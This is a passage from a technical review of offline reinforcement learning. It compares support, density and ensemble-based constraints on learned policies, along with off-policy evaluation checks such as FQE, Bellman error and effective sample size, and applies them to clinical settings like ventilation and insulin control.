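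### BEAR's kernel distance

BEAR cannot check support directly because it does not know the behavior policy. It fits a Gaussian model to the logged actions, draws a few actions from the model and a few from the actor, and computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two samples:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) − 2 × average k(x, y) + average k(y, y′)

The actions *x* come from the behavior model and the actions *y* from the actor. The kernel *k* is 1 for two identical actions and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The averages run over all pairs, including each action paired with itself.

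With infinitely many samples, the distance is zero only if the actor's action distribution is identical to the logged one, so minimizing it would make the actor copy the logged frequencies. With few samples, the distance cannot distinguish those frequencies. In one-dimensional simulations with about 1 to 10 samples, Kumar and colleagues found that samples from a Gaussian were slightly closer to samples from a uniform distribution over its support than to a second set of samples from the same Gaussian. They therefore treat the sampled distance as a rough support constraint.

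A small example shows how far the approximation goes. Suppose the log contains action A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and the kernel is 0 between different actions. The expected squared distances are:

| Learned policy | 4 samples from each | 100 samples from each |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the log | 0.16 | 0.006 |
| Always takes A | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Always takes B | 1.36 | 1.28 |
| Always takes C, which the log never shows | 1.76 | 1.68 |

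With four samples, the penalty for always taking A is no larger than the penalty for copying the log, as a support constraint requires. With 100 samples, it is 13 times as large. Always taking B incurs a large penalty at either sample size, although B is well inside the support. The constraint therefore discourages B almost as strongly as C, even if B is the better action.

The wide kernels that BEAR uses in practice have a different weakness. When the kernel is much wider than the spread of the actions, the MMD depends almost entirely on the difference between the two policies' average actions. The drivers in the example pass an obstacle by steering to −1 or +1, equally often. With a Gaussian kernel of variance 20, one of the settings that Kumar and colleagues used, the MMD is 0.04 for always driving straight ahead and 0.22 for always passing on the right. BEAR's limit is 0.05. Sampling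 noise increases both values but does not change their order on average, so the constraint favors driving into the obstacle over passing it on the right.

The limit also applies to the average distance over logged states, so an actor with a distance of 0.01 in 90% of states and 0.4 in the rest averages 0.049 and stays within the limit.

Kumar and colleagues compared 4 samples with 10 on Hopper and Walker2d. Four gave slightly better returns, as their argument predicts. When they replaced the MMD with a KL penalty, Q-values often diverged, and even a carefully tuned KL penalty gave lower returns. These results favor the MMD over the KL divergence, but they do not show that the MMD kept the actor's actions inside the support.

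### SPOT puts a price on unlikely actions

SPOT works with the estimated density itself. Its starting point is the strict requirement that the action in every state exceed a density threshold. Wu and colleagues call this impractical, because it imposes a separate constraint for every state, and replace it with a limit on the average log density. The actor then maximizes

Q(s, π(s)) / (average |Q|) + λ log β̂(π(s) | s)

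The penalty increases in proportion to the drop in an action's log density. At λ = 0.1, an action that is 10 nats less likely than the alternative receives an extra penalty equal to one average Q-value. If the critic overestimates the action by more than this extra penalty, the actor will choose it, however far outside the support it lies. The average log density can still be high if the actor chooses well-supported actions in other states.

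In Wu and colleagues' density plots, the actor chose low-density actions more often as λ fell from 0.5 to 0.05. On Walker2d medium data, training failed at λ = 0.05 and 0.1, which they attribute to an overly loose constraint. This is some of the best evidence for the claim, because only the strength of the constraint changed. They did not report the value gap for the failed runs, so the role of overestimation is inferred.

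Wu and colleagues also compared methods at equal 5th percentiles of log density. SPOT had the highest scores at each level, while BEAR satisfied only a loose constraint and scored poorly. BEAR was so unstable that they left its failed runs out of the plot. Those runs might have shown most clearly whether BEAR failed because it left the support.

The same penalty can also work with one base algorithm and fail with another. SPOT normally builds on TD3, which has a deterministic actor, and this version scored 79.1 on the "medium-diverse" AntMaze task. A version built on SAC scored 22.2, and removing SAC's entropy bonus lowered the score to 0.0. Wu and colleagues attribute the low scores of both SAC versions to extrapolation error, even though the actor's objective still included the density penalty.

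### Four ways to limit the target actions

*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* sorts constraints into four types. It counts CQL as a density constraint because CQL's penalty, though applied to the critic, keeps the policy near the logged action frequencies.

| Type | What it allows | Examples | How it can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Policies with action probabilities close to the log's | TD3+BC, CQL | A small divergence can include some unsupported actions. |
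| Support | Any action above a density threshold | BCQ, BEAR, SPOT | The behavior model is wrong, or the limit covers only an average. |
| Sample | Logged actions only | IQL, one-step methods | The deployed actor can still output an unlogged action. |
| Neighborhood | Actions within a set distance of a logged one | ANQ | A nearby action can be unsupported where behavior hardly varies. |

ANQ, the paper's own method, needs no behavior model. For each logged action, a network proposes a shift that raises the Q-value. A value network then learns from the shifted actions with IQL's lopsided loss, so it approximates the highest Q-value in any of the neighborhoods. The radius adapts to the action's advantage A (its Q-value minus the state's value):

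radius = ε exp(−αA)

With ε = 0.1 and α = 1, the radius is 0.27 for an action with an advantage of −1 and 0.04 for one with an advantage of +1. The search therefore extends further around bad actions than around good ones, which stay nearly fixed. Training enforces the radius with a penalty on the size of the shift rather than a hard limit, so an action can move beyond it if the critic's value estimate rises steeply enough.

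The paper proves that, given enough logged actions in a state, their neighborhoods approximate the support there. If the behavior policy acted uniformly over Hopper's three action dimensions, each running from −1 to 1, the theorem would require at least 160,000 logged actions in the same state to guarantee an error of at most 0.2 with 95% confidence. A log with continuous states typically has one action per state, so in practice the method relies on the network to generalize from similar states, which the theorem does not cover.

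The paper's table of D4RL results allows a comparison by type. These are averages over 15 robot datasets and 6 AntMaze tasks:

| Type | Method | Robots | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | TD3+BC | 67.5 | 20.0 |
| Density | CQL | 67.3 | 36.3 |
| Support | BCQ | 64.5 | 23.8 |
| Support | BEAR | 38.8 | 23.7 |
| Support | SPOT | 76.0 | 59.9 |
| Sample | One-step | 69.4 | 18.8 |
| Sample | IQL | 68.9 | 65.4 |
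| Neighborhood | ANQ | 79.6 | 73.6 |

The three support methods span 37 points on the robots, nearly the whole range of the table. How a method enforces its constraint, and what else it does, matters at least as much as the type. (The AntMaze scores for BCQ and BEAR come from an older release of the data.)

A more direct test varies the size of ANQ's neighborhoods and holds everything else fixed. As the neighborhoods grew, the learned Q-values rose and in some runs diverged, while scores rose and then fell. This fits the claim well, since searching further from the logged actions eventually made the value estimates unreliable, and allowing no search lowered returns somewhat. But better policies also have higher true values, and the paper does not compare the Q-values with realized returns, so it isn't clear at what neighborhood size overestimation began.

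### States that need constraints of different strength

In *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue against density constraints, which set a single limit on the agent's distance from the behavior policy. They give the example of driving, where nearly everyone brakes at a red light but people merge onto a motorway in many ways, some of them bad. A limit tight enough for the red light also keeps the agent close to the bad merges. A support constraint should avoid this problem because it lets the agent choose freely among the actions in the log. They reweight CQL's penalty to approximate such a constraint.

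Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that SPOT does not have this freedom. Its penalty favors more likely actions even when all of them are well inside the support. If a state's log contains a bad action 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, the good action's normalized Q-value has to exceed the bad one's by 2.2λ before the actor will choose it.

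A small grid example illustrates this. The agent can move only right or down, and only one zigzag path leads to the goal. The behavior policy takes the correct action less often as the agent nears the goal. SPOT learned the correct action where it was fairly common in the dataset, but nearer the goal it learned the wrong action, which was common there.

Their method, OSC, uses a penalty that is nearly flat on both sides of the threshold and steep in between:

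penalty = −λ × sigmoid(k × (log β̂(a | s) − log ε))

Here ε is the density threshold and *k* sets the steepness. The constraint treats all actions inside the support almost the same. Far outside the support it flattens out, so an actor that has strayed there gets almost no signal to return. At *k* = 1, the slope 10 nats below the threshold is about 5,500 times smaller than at the threshold.

The steep part makes OSC sensitive to errors in the behavior model near the boundary. Gao and colleagues therefore use a diffusion model, and OSC did poorly on many datasets when they replaced it with a VAE. With the diffusion model, OSC beat SPOT's penalty on all nine robot datasets they tested. Both versions used the same type of behavior model, so this is good evidence that the shape of the penalty matters. A moderate threshold worked best. Gao and colleagues report only scores, so the gain could come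 from better choices inside the support, fewer actions outside it, or useful actions just beyond it.

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, connect several constraint types through one adjustable number, *w*. Their ideal policy is proportional to

β(a | s)ʷ × exp(Q(s, a) / temperature)

If two actions have equal Q-values and make up 80% and 20% of the log, the policy takes each half the time at *w* = 0, which is a support constraint. At *w* = 1, a KL constraint, it takes them 80% and 20% of the time. At *w* = 2 the shares are 94% and 6%, and at larger values the policy takes the more common action even more often.

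The algorithm, ACPO, adjusts *w* during training, raising it when the average log density of the actor's actions falls below a target and lowering it when the average is above. The curve of *w* is therefore a rough record of violations. It typically rose early in training and then declined. Han and colleagues attribute the early rise to a critic that is still poorly calibrated, but *w* responds only to likelihood, so the curve does not directly measure value errors. ACPO also applies one *w* to all states, so the red light and the motorway get the same setting.

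ACPO's constraint is only as reliable as its behavior model. Han and colleagues added noise to logged actions and tested whether a Gaussian model and a VAE gave the noisy actions lower densities than the originals. The Gaussian model's densities were clearly lower, but the VAE's often were not, and ACPO scored noticeably lower with the VAE on two Walker2d datasets. With such a model, the constraint can appear satisfied while the actor is outside the support.

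### What the scores of constrained and unconstrained agents show

In the CQL paper's table of D4RL results, BEAR scored far above unconstrained SAC on HalfCheetah medium data and slightly below it on random data. As the claim predicts, the constraint helped where the logged data were narrow and slightly lowered the score where they were broad.

The pattern did not fully survive a rerun. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* retrained both algorithms on a later release of the datasets:

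| HalfCheetah dataset | SAC, CQL paper | BEAR, CQL paper | SAC, rerun | BEAR, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | −4.3 | 38.6 | 55.2 | 42.8 |
| Random | 30.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 | 12.6 |

In the rerun, the unconstrained agent did better on HalfCheetah even with medium data, though its scores varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 27.8). On the other two robots, the constraint made a large difference. Unconstrained SAC scored 0.8 on Hopper medium and −0.3 on Walker2d medium, while BEAR, which is constrained, scored 55.3 and 59.8. Over 18 datasets, SAC averaged 16.2 and BEAR 52.4. Constraints clearly help this kind of agent, but HalfCheetah, the robot in the most familiar example, gives only weak evidence that they do.

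Constrained agents can also do much worse than behavior cloning. On Hopper medium-expert data, the CQL paper lists scores of 4.0 for BEAR and 111.9 for behavior cloning. If the constraint reliably kept the agent among good logged actions, the agent should not score so far below one that copies them. The rerun again differs, with 66.2 for BEAR and 53.9 for behavior cloning.

Scores for the same method can differ even on the same dataset release. For BEAR on Walker2d medium-expert, the rerun lists 107.0 and the ANQ paper lists 22.1. Differences of a few points between constraint types mean little compared with that gap.

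### High scores without a constraint on the policy

The strongest evidence against the need for policy constraints comes from the paper that did the rerun. Its method, SAC-N, is ordinary SAC with N critics instead of two. Both the target and the actor's objective use the lowest of the N Q-values. SAC-N has no behavior model or imitation term.

If the critics' estimates for an action are normally distributed, the lowest of N is on average about 0.56 standard deviations below their mean for 2 critics, 1.54 for 10, 2.25 for 50 and 3.04 for 500. The same selection effect that inflates the maximum over actions lowers the minimum over critics. The more the critics disagree about an action, the more taking the minimum lowers its estimated value. During training on HalfCheetah medium, this reduction was much larger for random actions than for logged ones, and the difference grew with N.

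Averaged over the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets of the three robots, the published scores are:

| Method | Year | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 2021 | 75.3 |
| SPOT | 2022 | 85.9 |
| ACPO | 2026 | 89.2 |
| ANQ | 2025 | 89.8 |
| OSC | 2025 | 90.9 |
| SAC-N | 2021 | 92.7 |
| EDAC (SAC-N with diversified critics) | 2021 | 93.5 |

Methods that never compare the policy with the logged data scored slightly higher than later methods built around that comparison. The conditions were unequal, though, because SAC-N trained for 3 million steps and SPOT for 1 million, and the researchers chose SAC-N's number of critics for each task by testing in the simulator.

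The paper also sampled 500,000 state-action pairs from each medium dataset and measured the distance between each logged action and the action that the trained policy chose in the same state. SAC-N and EDAC chose from a wider range of actions than CQL. Distance does not measure support, and the paper reports no likelihoods. Some of the distant actions may have been rare but supported, and the critics may have valued others correctly even though they were not in the log.

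The number of critics needed varied enormously:

| Robot | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 10 |
| Walker2d | 20 (100 on expert data) | 10 |
| Hopper | 200 to 500 | 50 |

These counts help explain why smaller ensembles had failed. In the CQL paper's comparison, the minimum over 20 critics still predicted impossibly high returns on Hopper medium. SAC-N used 500 critics on that dataset. With 50 critics, it scored 7.3 on Hopper medium and 2.3 on Hopper expert.

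The obstacle was agreement among the critics rather than their number. If two critics' Q-values both rise by 50 per unit of distance in some direction, an action 0.2 units away gains 10 under both, and so does the minimum. If one rises and the other falls at that rate, the minimum drops by 10. EDAC adds a term to the critics' loss that makes their Q-values slope in different directions at logged actions. With the same 50 critics, this raised the scores from 7.3 to 101.6 on Hopper medium and from 2.3 to 110.1 on Hopper expert.

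On medium-replay data, the paper reports that five or fewer critics were enough, but in the CQL paper 20 critics overestimated by 2,470 on the "mixed" Hopper dataset. The two papers used different data releases and implementations, and the published results do not show which of these differences mattered.

High scores also did not require exact value estimates. On Walker2d expert data, EDAC earned 5,236 per episode, or a discounted return of about 520 if rewards arrive at a steady rate. Its average Q-value was 392, roughly a quarter lower. The EDAC paper also tested a more direct way to increase the critics' disagreement, adding a bonus for variance in their Q-values at logged actions. A weak bonus made the Q-values overflow, while a stronger one lowered them to −929 and produced a policy that earned only 368. EDAC worked because its critics' Q-values varied much more for random actions (standard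 deviation 10.5) than for logged ones (1.2).

SAC-N and EDAC are therefore evidence against the idea that an agent must stay close to the logged actions. They are still consistent with the broader idea that it must stay where its value estimates are reliable, because the penalty for disagreement is another way of trying to keep it there. This penalty can fail when data are scarce. On 5,000 transitions of human demonstrations for the pen-turning task, SAC-N scored 9.5, below behavior cloning's 25.8, while EDAC scored 52.1.

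### Good scores from the wrong rewards

On many D4RL tasks, an agent can score well without accurate Q-values, so a high score on those tasks is not evidence that its Q-values are accurate. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced the logged rewards with zeros or with the dataset's average reward. On many tasks, the resulting agents were competitive with agents trained on the real rewards.

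This is less strange than it sounds, because if every reward is zero, every correct Q-value is also zero, and an actor with an imitation term only imitates the data. Imitation is enough to score well on expert data, where behavior cloning scored between 92 and 109 on the three robots in the rerun above.

An agent can even learn something useful from a constant positive reward. Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, which cuts off the reward, so the critic learns to assign lower values to actions that lead to falls, even without information about speed. HalfCheetah episodes do not end early, so a constant reward gives every action the same return.

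In these cases the constraint produces the good score, and the Q-values contribute little or nothing. A constrained agent's good score on expert data is therefore not evidence that its value estimates are accurate. Scores far above imitation are more informative. On Hopper medium, cloning scored 54.1 in the rerun and SAC-N scored 100.3, a gap too large to explain by copying the logged actions, though avoiding falls might account for part of it. Training the same agent once with the real rewards and once with every reward replaced by the average would show how much of the score depends on learning which actions earn more.

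### Newer benchmarks

Han and colleagues also tested ACPO on NeoRL2, a 2025 benchmark with tasks modeled on industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare. Its datasets are smaller and cover less, and some tasks include delays or outside disturbances. The methods rank differently than they do on D4RL. Over seven tasks, EDAC averaged 53.0, below behavior cloning's 62.1, while TD3+BC averaged 64.1 and ACPO 73.2.

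Almost all of EDAC's deficit comes from Simglucose, the healthcare task:

| | Cloning | TD3+BC | ACPO | CQL | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simglucose | 75.1 | 74.2 | 94.9 | 11.0 | 8.1 |
| Average of the other six tasks | 60.0 | 62.4 | 69.6 | 64.3 | 60.5 |

On Simglucose, the methods that tie the actor directly to the logged actions did well, and the two that rely on pessimistic critics collapsed. On the other six tasks, EDAC matched cloning and CQL did slightly better than TD3+BC. The benchmark weakens the case that many critics can replace a policy constraint everywhere, but the evidence comes mainly from one task, with three training runs per method for ACPO. The table contains no likelihoods or value gaps, so it is unclear whether CQL and EDAC failed on Simglucose by choosing unsupported actions or by underestimating good ones.

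Lin and colleagues' OGBench result comes closer to testing the constraint itself. The CQL setting with the most actions inside the cloned policy's usual range did not have the highest success rate. The critic may have been accurate somewhat beyond that range, or a stronger penalty may have improved its ranking of the actions inside it. Without the value gap at each setting, we cannot rule out either explanation.

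## What can be checked without a simulator

Measuring the value gap means running the policy, which for a ventilator means trying it on patients. Many other measurements need only the log and the trained agent, or one more model fitted to the log:

| Measurement | What it needs | Available for each action at run time? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the log contains the action (if actions are discrete) | Log | Yes |
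| Q-value above the highest possible return | Log and the reward's definition | Yes |
| Disagreement between critics | Log | Yes |
| Q-values of random actions minus those of logged ones | Log | No, a new state has no logged action |
| Q-value curve during training | Log | No |
| Predicted values against logged returns | Log | No |
| Log-likelihood or reconstruction error | Fitted behavior model | Yes |
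| Value from a newly trained critic | Fitted critic | Yes, but not its error |
| Effective sample size | Fitted behavior model | No |
| Familiarity of the states the policy reaches | Fitted state model and deployment | Yes, for each state |
| Value gap | Deployment | No, the return is known only later |

### Predicted values against logged returns

The simplest substitute for the learned policy's realized return is the average discounted return of the logged episodes. A researcher subtracts this from the critic's average Q-value for the learned policy's actions at the initial states. But the behavior policy produced the logged return, and the learned policy should earn more if training has worked, so a positive difference can mean overestimation, real improvement or both.

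*Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* relies on this comparison. A robot played checkers with five people while varying its facial expression and the difficulty of the game. Its reward, between −1 and 1, was highest when the player was losing but happy. The log has only 232 steps, the robot chose its actions at random, and the average logged return was −1.36. The researchers trained six algorithms with 48 settings each:

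| Algorithm | Average predicted value | Minus the logged return | Range across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −0.39 | +0.97 | −1.13 to 0.13 |
| BCQ | 0.32 | +1.68 | 0.08 to 0.67 |
| Double DQN | 0.39 | +1.75 | 0.14 to 0.65 |
| DQN | 0.75 | +2.11 | 0.45 to 1.07 |
| SAC | 2.24 | +3.60 | 1.45 to 3.31 |
| NFQ (an early form of deep Q-learning) | 29.75 | +31.11 | 3.70 to 323.68 |

The paper treats the logged return as the ground truth and concludes that the algorithms generally overestimate, CQL least of all. The table proves overestimation only in some of the NFQ runs. At γ = 0.99 no return can exceed 100, so a prediction of 323.68 must be too high. The other five algorithms' predictions are far below that limit and could be correct, since random play is easy to improve on and a policy could quite possibly earn 0.4 from the initial states.

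The scoring makes the differences even harder to interpret. For each run, the researchers used the checkpoint whose prediction was closest to the logged return, so each reported difference is the smallest of any checkpoint in that run. A critic can have a small difference even if it has learned almost nothing. One that always output 0 would be off by 1.36, compared with 1.44 for BCQ's best setting.

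The log covers 63% of the 162 state-action pairs. Because the robot acted at random, the missing pairs are still inside the support, and any overestimation of their values comes from the small size of the log.

A cleaner check is to train a separate critic to evaluate the behavior policy and compare its predictions with held-out logged returns. The predictions and returns then describe the same policy, so the difference should be close to zero. This tests whether the network and data are good enough to predict returns, but not whether the values of the learned policy's new actions are right.

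### Q-value curves as a stopping signal

With most algorithms, the warning sign is a Q-value curve that keeps rising, but with CQL it is a curve that rises and then falls. In *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021) track the average Q-value of the logged actions during CQL training and recommend deploying the latest checkpoint at the peak. The average normally rises at first. With too much training on too little data, CQL's penalty pushes the values of other actions so low that the logged actions have the highest values, and the policy drifts back towards imitating them. The low values also spread through the training targets, which makes the average fall.

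They tested the rule on a real robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it in a tray. The log held 200 trajectories, 35% of them successful. The Q-values rose and then fell, and the rule selected epoch 50, just after the peak:

| Epoch | 50 | 75 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in 9 trials | 7 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

With nine trials each, the difference between seven and four could be chance, but the decline over the whole run fits the rule.

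Even when the curve doesn't fall, the network may have the opposite problem and be unable to fit its targets. Kumar and colleagues detect this from the temporal-difference (TD) error, the difference between a Q-value and its target on a logged transition. In a simulated 30-step task, they found TD errors of 1 to 2, which could add up to an error of 30 to 60 in the Q-values. True values in that task differ by at most 30. They made the same diagnosis on a second real robot and so used a larger policy network. Successes rose from 0 of 12 trials on each of two tasks to 9 of 12 on one and 8 of 12 on the other.

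The stopping rule is specific to conservative methods. *RAMBO-RL* (2022), which learns a model of the environment, uses almost the opposite rule to choose between settings. It picks the setting with the lowest sum of the average final Q-value and its variance late in training, though tuning in the simulator still gave better results. The two rules guard against different errors, since CQL can push Q-values too low while other methods let them inflate, so neither a high nor a low Q-value is a good sign in general.

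### Ranking policies by their critics

An operator choosing which of many trained policies to deploy needs to rank them correctly, but doesn't need accurate values. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether critics rank policies correctly. For each simulated task they trained 256 policies: 64 with behavior cloning, 128 with CRR, which imitates the logged actions that the critic rates highly, and 64 with D4PG, which maximizes the Q-value without constraining the policy to stay close to the logged actions. They ranked the policies by average Q-value at the initial states, then ran each one for 100 episodes.

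Nearly all the value estimates were too high, and D4PG's were too high by the most. On the tasks with a simulated humanoid, D4PG's policy appeared to be the best by these estimates but was actually the worst.

Paine and colleagues then re-evaluated every policy with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which holds the policy fixed and trains a new critic on the log, with r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) as the target. Overestimation fell considerably. The rank correlation between predicted and actual values was above 0.9 on most tasks for cloning and CRR, but it remained low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks.

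Paine and colleagues' new critics learned from the same log as the old ones, whereas Brandfonbrener and colleagues' independent critic also had new data. This result suggests that much of the bias can disappear without new data. The bias that remained for D4PG is what one would expect if the log contains too little information about the actions its policy chooses.

FQE has its own settings, which must also be chosen. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a chicken-and-egg situation. They propose a selection method without such settings and demonstrate it on Atari and other tasks with discrete actions. FQE's results can depend heavily on its settings. Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, used two versions of FQE to select policies for balancing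 a bicycle. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three policies ranked highest averaged 0.24 with one version and 0.88 with the other. On a simulated health task, the figures were 0 and 0.98.

*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) points out that most offline papers avoid the problem by reporting results for their best settings. A hospital that trained the same algorithm could not pick its settings that way, so it should expect lower performance than the published scores.

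### Why a low Bellman error does not mean accurate values

The Bellman error is the difference between a Q-value and its expected target. It looks like an ideal check because the log supplies the rewards and next states, and the error is zero everywhere only if all the values are correct. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show why it fails. If e is the error in the Q-value itself, then

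Bellman error = e(s, a) − γ · average of e(s′, a′)

Bellman error can be small even when a critic's values are far off, because errors in the same direction at a state and its successor mostly cancel. At γ = 0.99, a critic that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1. A critic that is 1 too high or 1 too low at random also has an average absolute Bellman error of 1, though its values are 100 times more accurate.

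Missing data make Bellman error a less reliable check, because a critic can overvalue an unlogged action and still have zero error on the logged transitions. Suppose every reward is zero, the discount factor is 0.99, and the log contains a single transition, from state A to state B. If the critic assigns 99 to the logged action in A and 100 to the policy's action in B, its Bellman error is zero, although both true values are 0. The log contains no transition from B, so the value of 100 is never checked against data.

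Fujimoto and colleagues confirmed the problem on simulated robots. They evaluated an expert policy using data from a noisy copy of it, which took a random action 10% of the time and added noise to the rest. One method, Bellman residual minimization (BRM), minimizes the Bellman error directly. The value errors below are percentages of the average true value:

| Robot | BRM: squared Bellman error | BRM: value error | FQE: squared Bellman error | FQE: value error |
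|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.02 | 36% | 1,375.71 | 13% |
| Hopper | 3.50 | 47% | 17.56 | 3% |
| Walker2d | 2.10 | 37% | 88.75 | 4% |

Choosing the critic with the lower Bellman error would have been wrong on all three robots.

Zitovsky and colleagues replied that the Bellman error can still select good policies if researchers estimate it properly. When outcomes are random, the squared error on single transitions also includes the variance of the outcomes. They therefore train a regression model to predict the average target and measure each Q-value's distance from that prediction. They chose five out of 100 Q-functions on each Atari dataset and scored the choice from 0% (the worst five) to 100% (the best five):

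| Selection method | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression-based Bellman error | 95% | 81% | 69% | 65% |
| FQE (one dataset per game) | 98% | 41% | 53% | 34% |

*Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objects that choosing the regression model is another unsolved selection problem. Zitovsky and colleagues choose it by prediction error on held-out data, as in ordinary supervised learning. But their method needs discrete actions, a log that covers states and actions well, and some candidates with a low Bellman error. The coverage condition is the hardest to meet in a hospital, where clinicians avoid most of the possible treatments.

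### Ventilator settings that clinicians rarely use

When treatments are discrete, a hospital can start by counting which ones appear in its records. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) divided six ventilator settings into ranges, which gave 26,880 possible combinations. Only 1,870 of them, or 6.9%, occurred in the patient records. *IntelliLung* removed the rest from the policy's options because an algorithm may overestimate the value of an unseen combination and choose it despite safeguards. This rule applies to the records as a whole, so a combination that clinicians used for one kind of patient stays available for every other kind, even those who never received it.

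*Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2022) compares the ventilator settings that learned policies recommended with those clinicians chose. Double DQN often recommended breath volumes above 15 ml per kg of body weight, which clinicians rarely used and which studies associate with lung injury. DeepVent, the paper's agent based on CQL, mostly recommended 5 to 7.5 ml per kg, within the usual range of 4 to 8. The paper shows these frequencies as histograms without percentages, so the share of rare recommendations can't be compared with other studies.

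In the DeepVent study, FQE also gave double DQN an average value above 1, the highest possible return, so a newly trained critic can overestimate too. FQE estimated a value of 0.743 for DeepVent and 0.502 for the clinicians.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such FQE scores hold up. They ran the policies on 98 "digital twins", simulated patients based on a model of the heart and lungs, and recorded how often blood gases and airway pressure all met the safety limits:

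| Policy | FQE score | Within safety limits |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| BCQ | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| T-CQL (the paper's method) | 0.87 | 48.0% |

DeepVent scored far above the clinicians on FQE but below them on the twins. The two columns measure different things, since the FQE score mainly reflects survival. The twins are also only models, and there are few of them (T-CQL's lead over the clinicians amounts to about four twins). Still, a high FQE score did not guarantee safe settings.

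### How rare actions shrink the effective sample

Importance weighting estimates a policy's return without a critic. It reweights the logged histories so that those resembling the learned policy count for more:

weight of a history = product over its steps of π(a | s) / β(a | s)

The estimate is the weighted average of the logged returns. If the learned policy always gives the same treatment in a given state, a history has nonzero weight only if the clinician chose the policy's treatment at every step, as *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) explains.

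Suppose a log has 1,000 patients with ten decisions each, and clinicians choose the recommended treatment 80% of the time. About 107 patient histories match the recommendations at all ten decisions. If clinicians give one of the ten recommended treatments only 5% of the time, about 7 histories match. With two such treatments, the expected number is below one.

When the weights are unequal, the usual summary is the effective sample size:

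effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one patient, who received a very rare treatment, has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 199² / 10,099, or about 4. That patient's outcome would determine half the estimate.

The effective sample size is therefore also a rough measure of how far the policy departs from the log. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* reports values of 705 to 785 for its learned policies, against 1,000 for current practice. Earlier attempts on the same data reached a few hundred at most. The improvement came from making recommendations only where similar patients had several reasonable treatment options.

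A small effective sample can also make a terrible policy look good. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* gives the example of an agent that never treats critically ill patients. Clinicians almost always treat these patients, so their histories get weights near zero. Most of the deaths then barely count in the estimate, and the policy scores well.

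### Checking each action while the agent runs

At run time, an agent can compare an action's log-likelihood with a threshold set on held-out data, check how much its critics disagree, or look the action up in a list of actions observed for similar patients. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) describes a version of the last check that sorts possible treatments into accepted, rejected and unobserved, so the clinician can see where data are missing.

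Hard limits are simpler and don't depend on the critic being right. Beolet, Adenis and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control*, trained agents to control insulin pumps and restricted them to 0 to 10 units per hour, a range that covers 99.7% of the logged deliveries other than mealtime doses. A separate rule, also independent of the critic, stops all insulin when it predicts dangerously low blood sugar.

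Yu and colleagues suggest using T-CQL's uncertainty score as a warning flag. The score is the variance of one network output across the patient's recent history, so it describes the state and is the same for every action. It could also be high just because the patient's condition is changing quickly. They tested the policy in their experiments but did not test the flag.

Any alarm for unusual actions will sometimes go off for ordinary ones. If the threshold is the 5th percentile of logged actions, this happens in 5% of decisions. A patient ventilated for 72 hours, with a decision every four hours, has 18 decisions. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 60%. A 1st-percentile threshold would lower it to about 17%, but would miss more moderately unusual actions.
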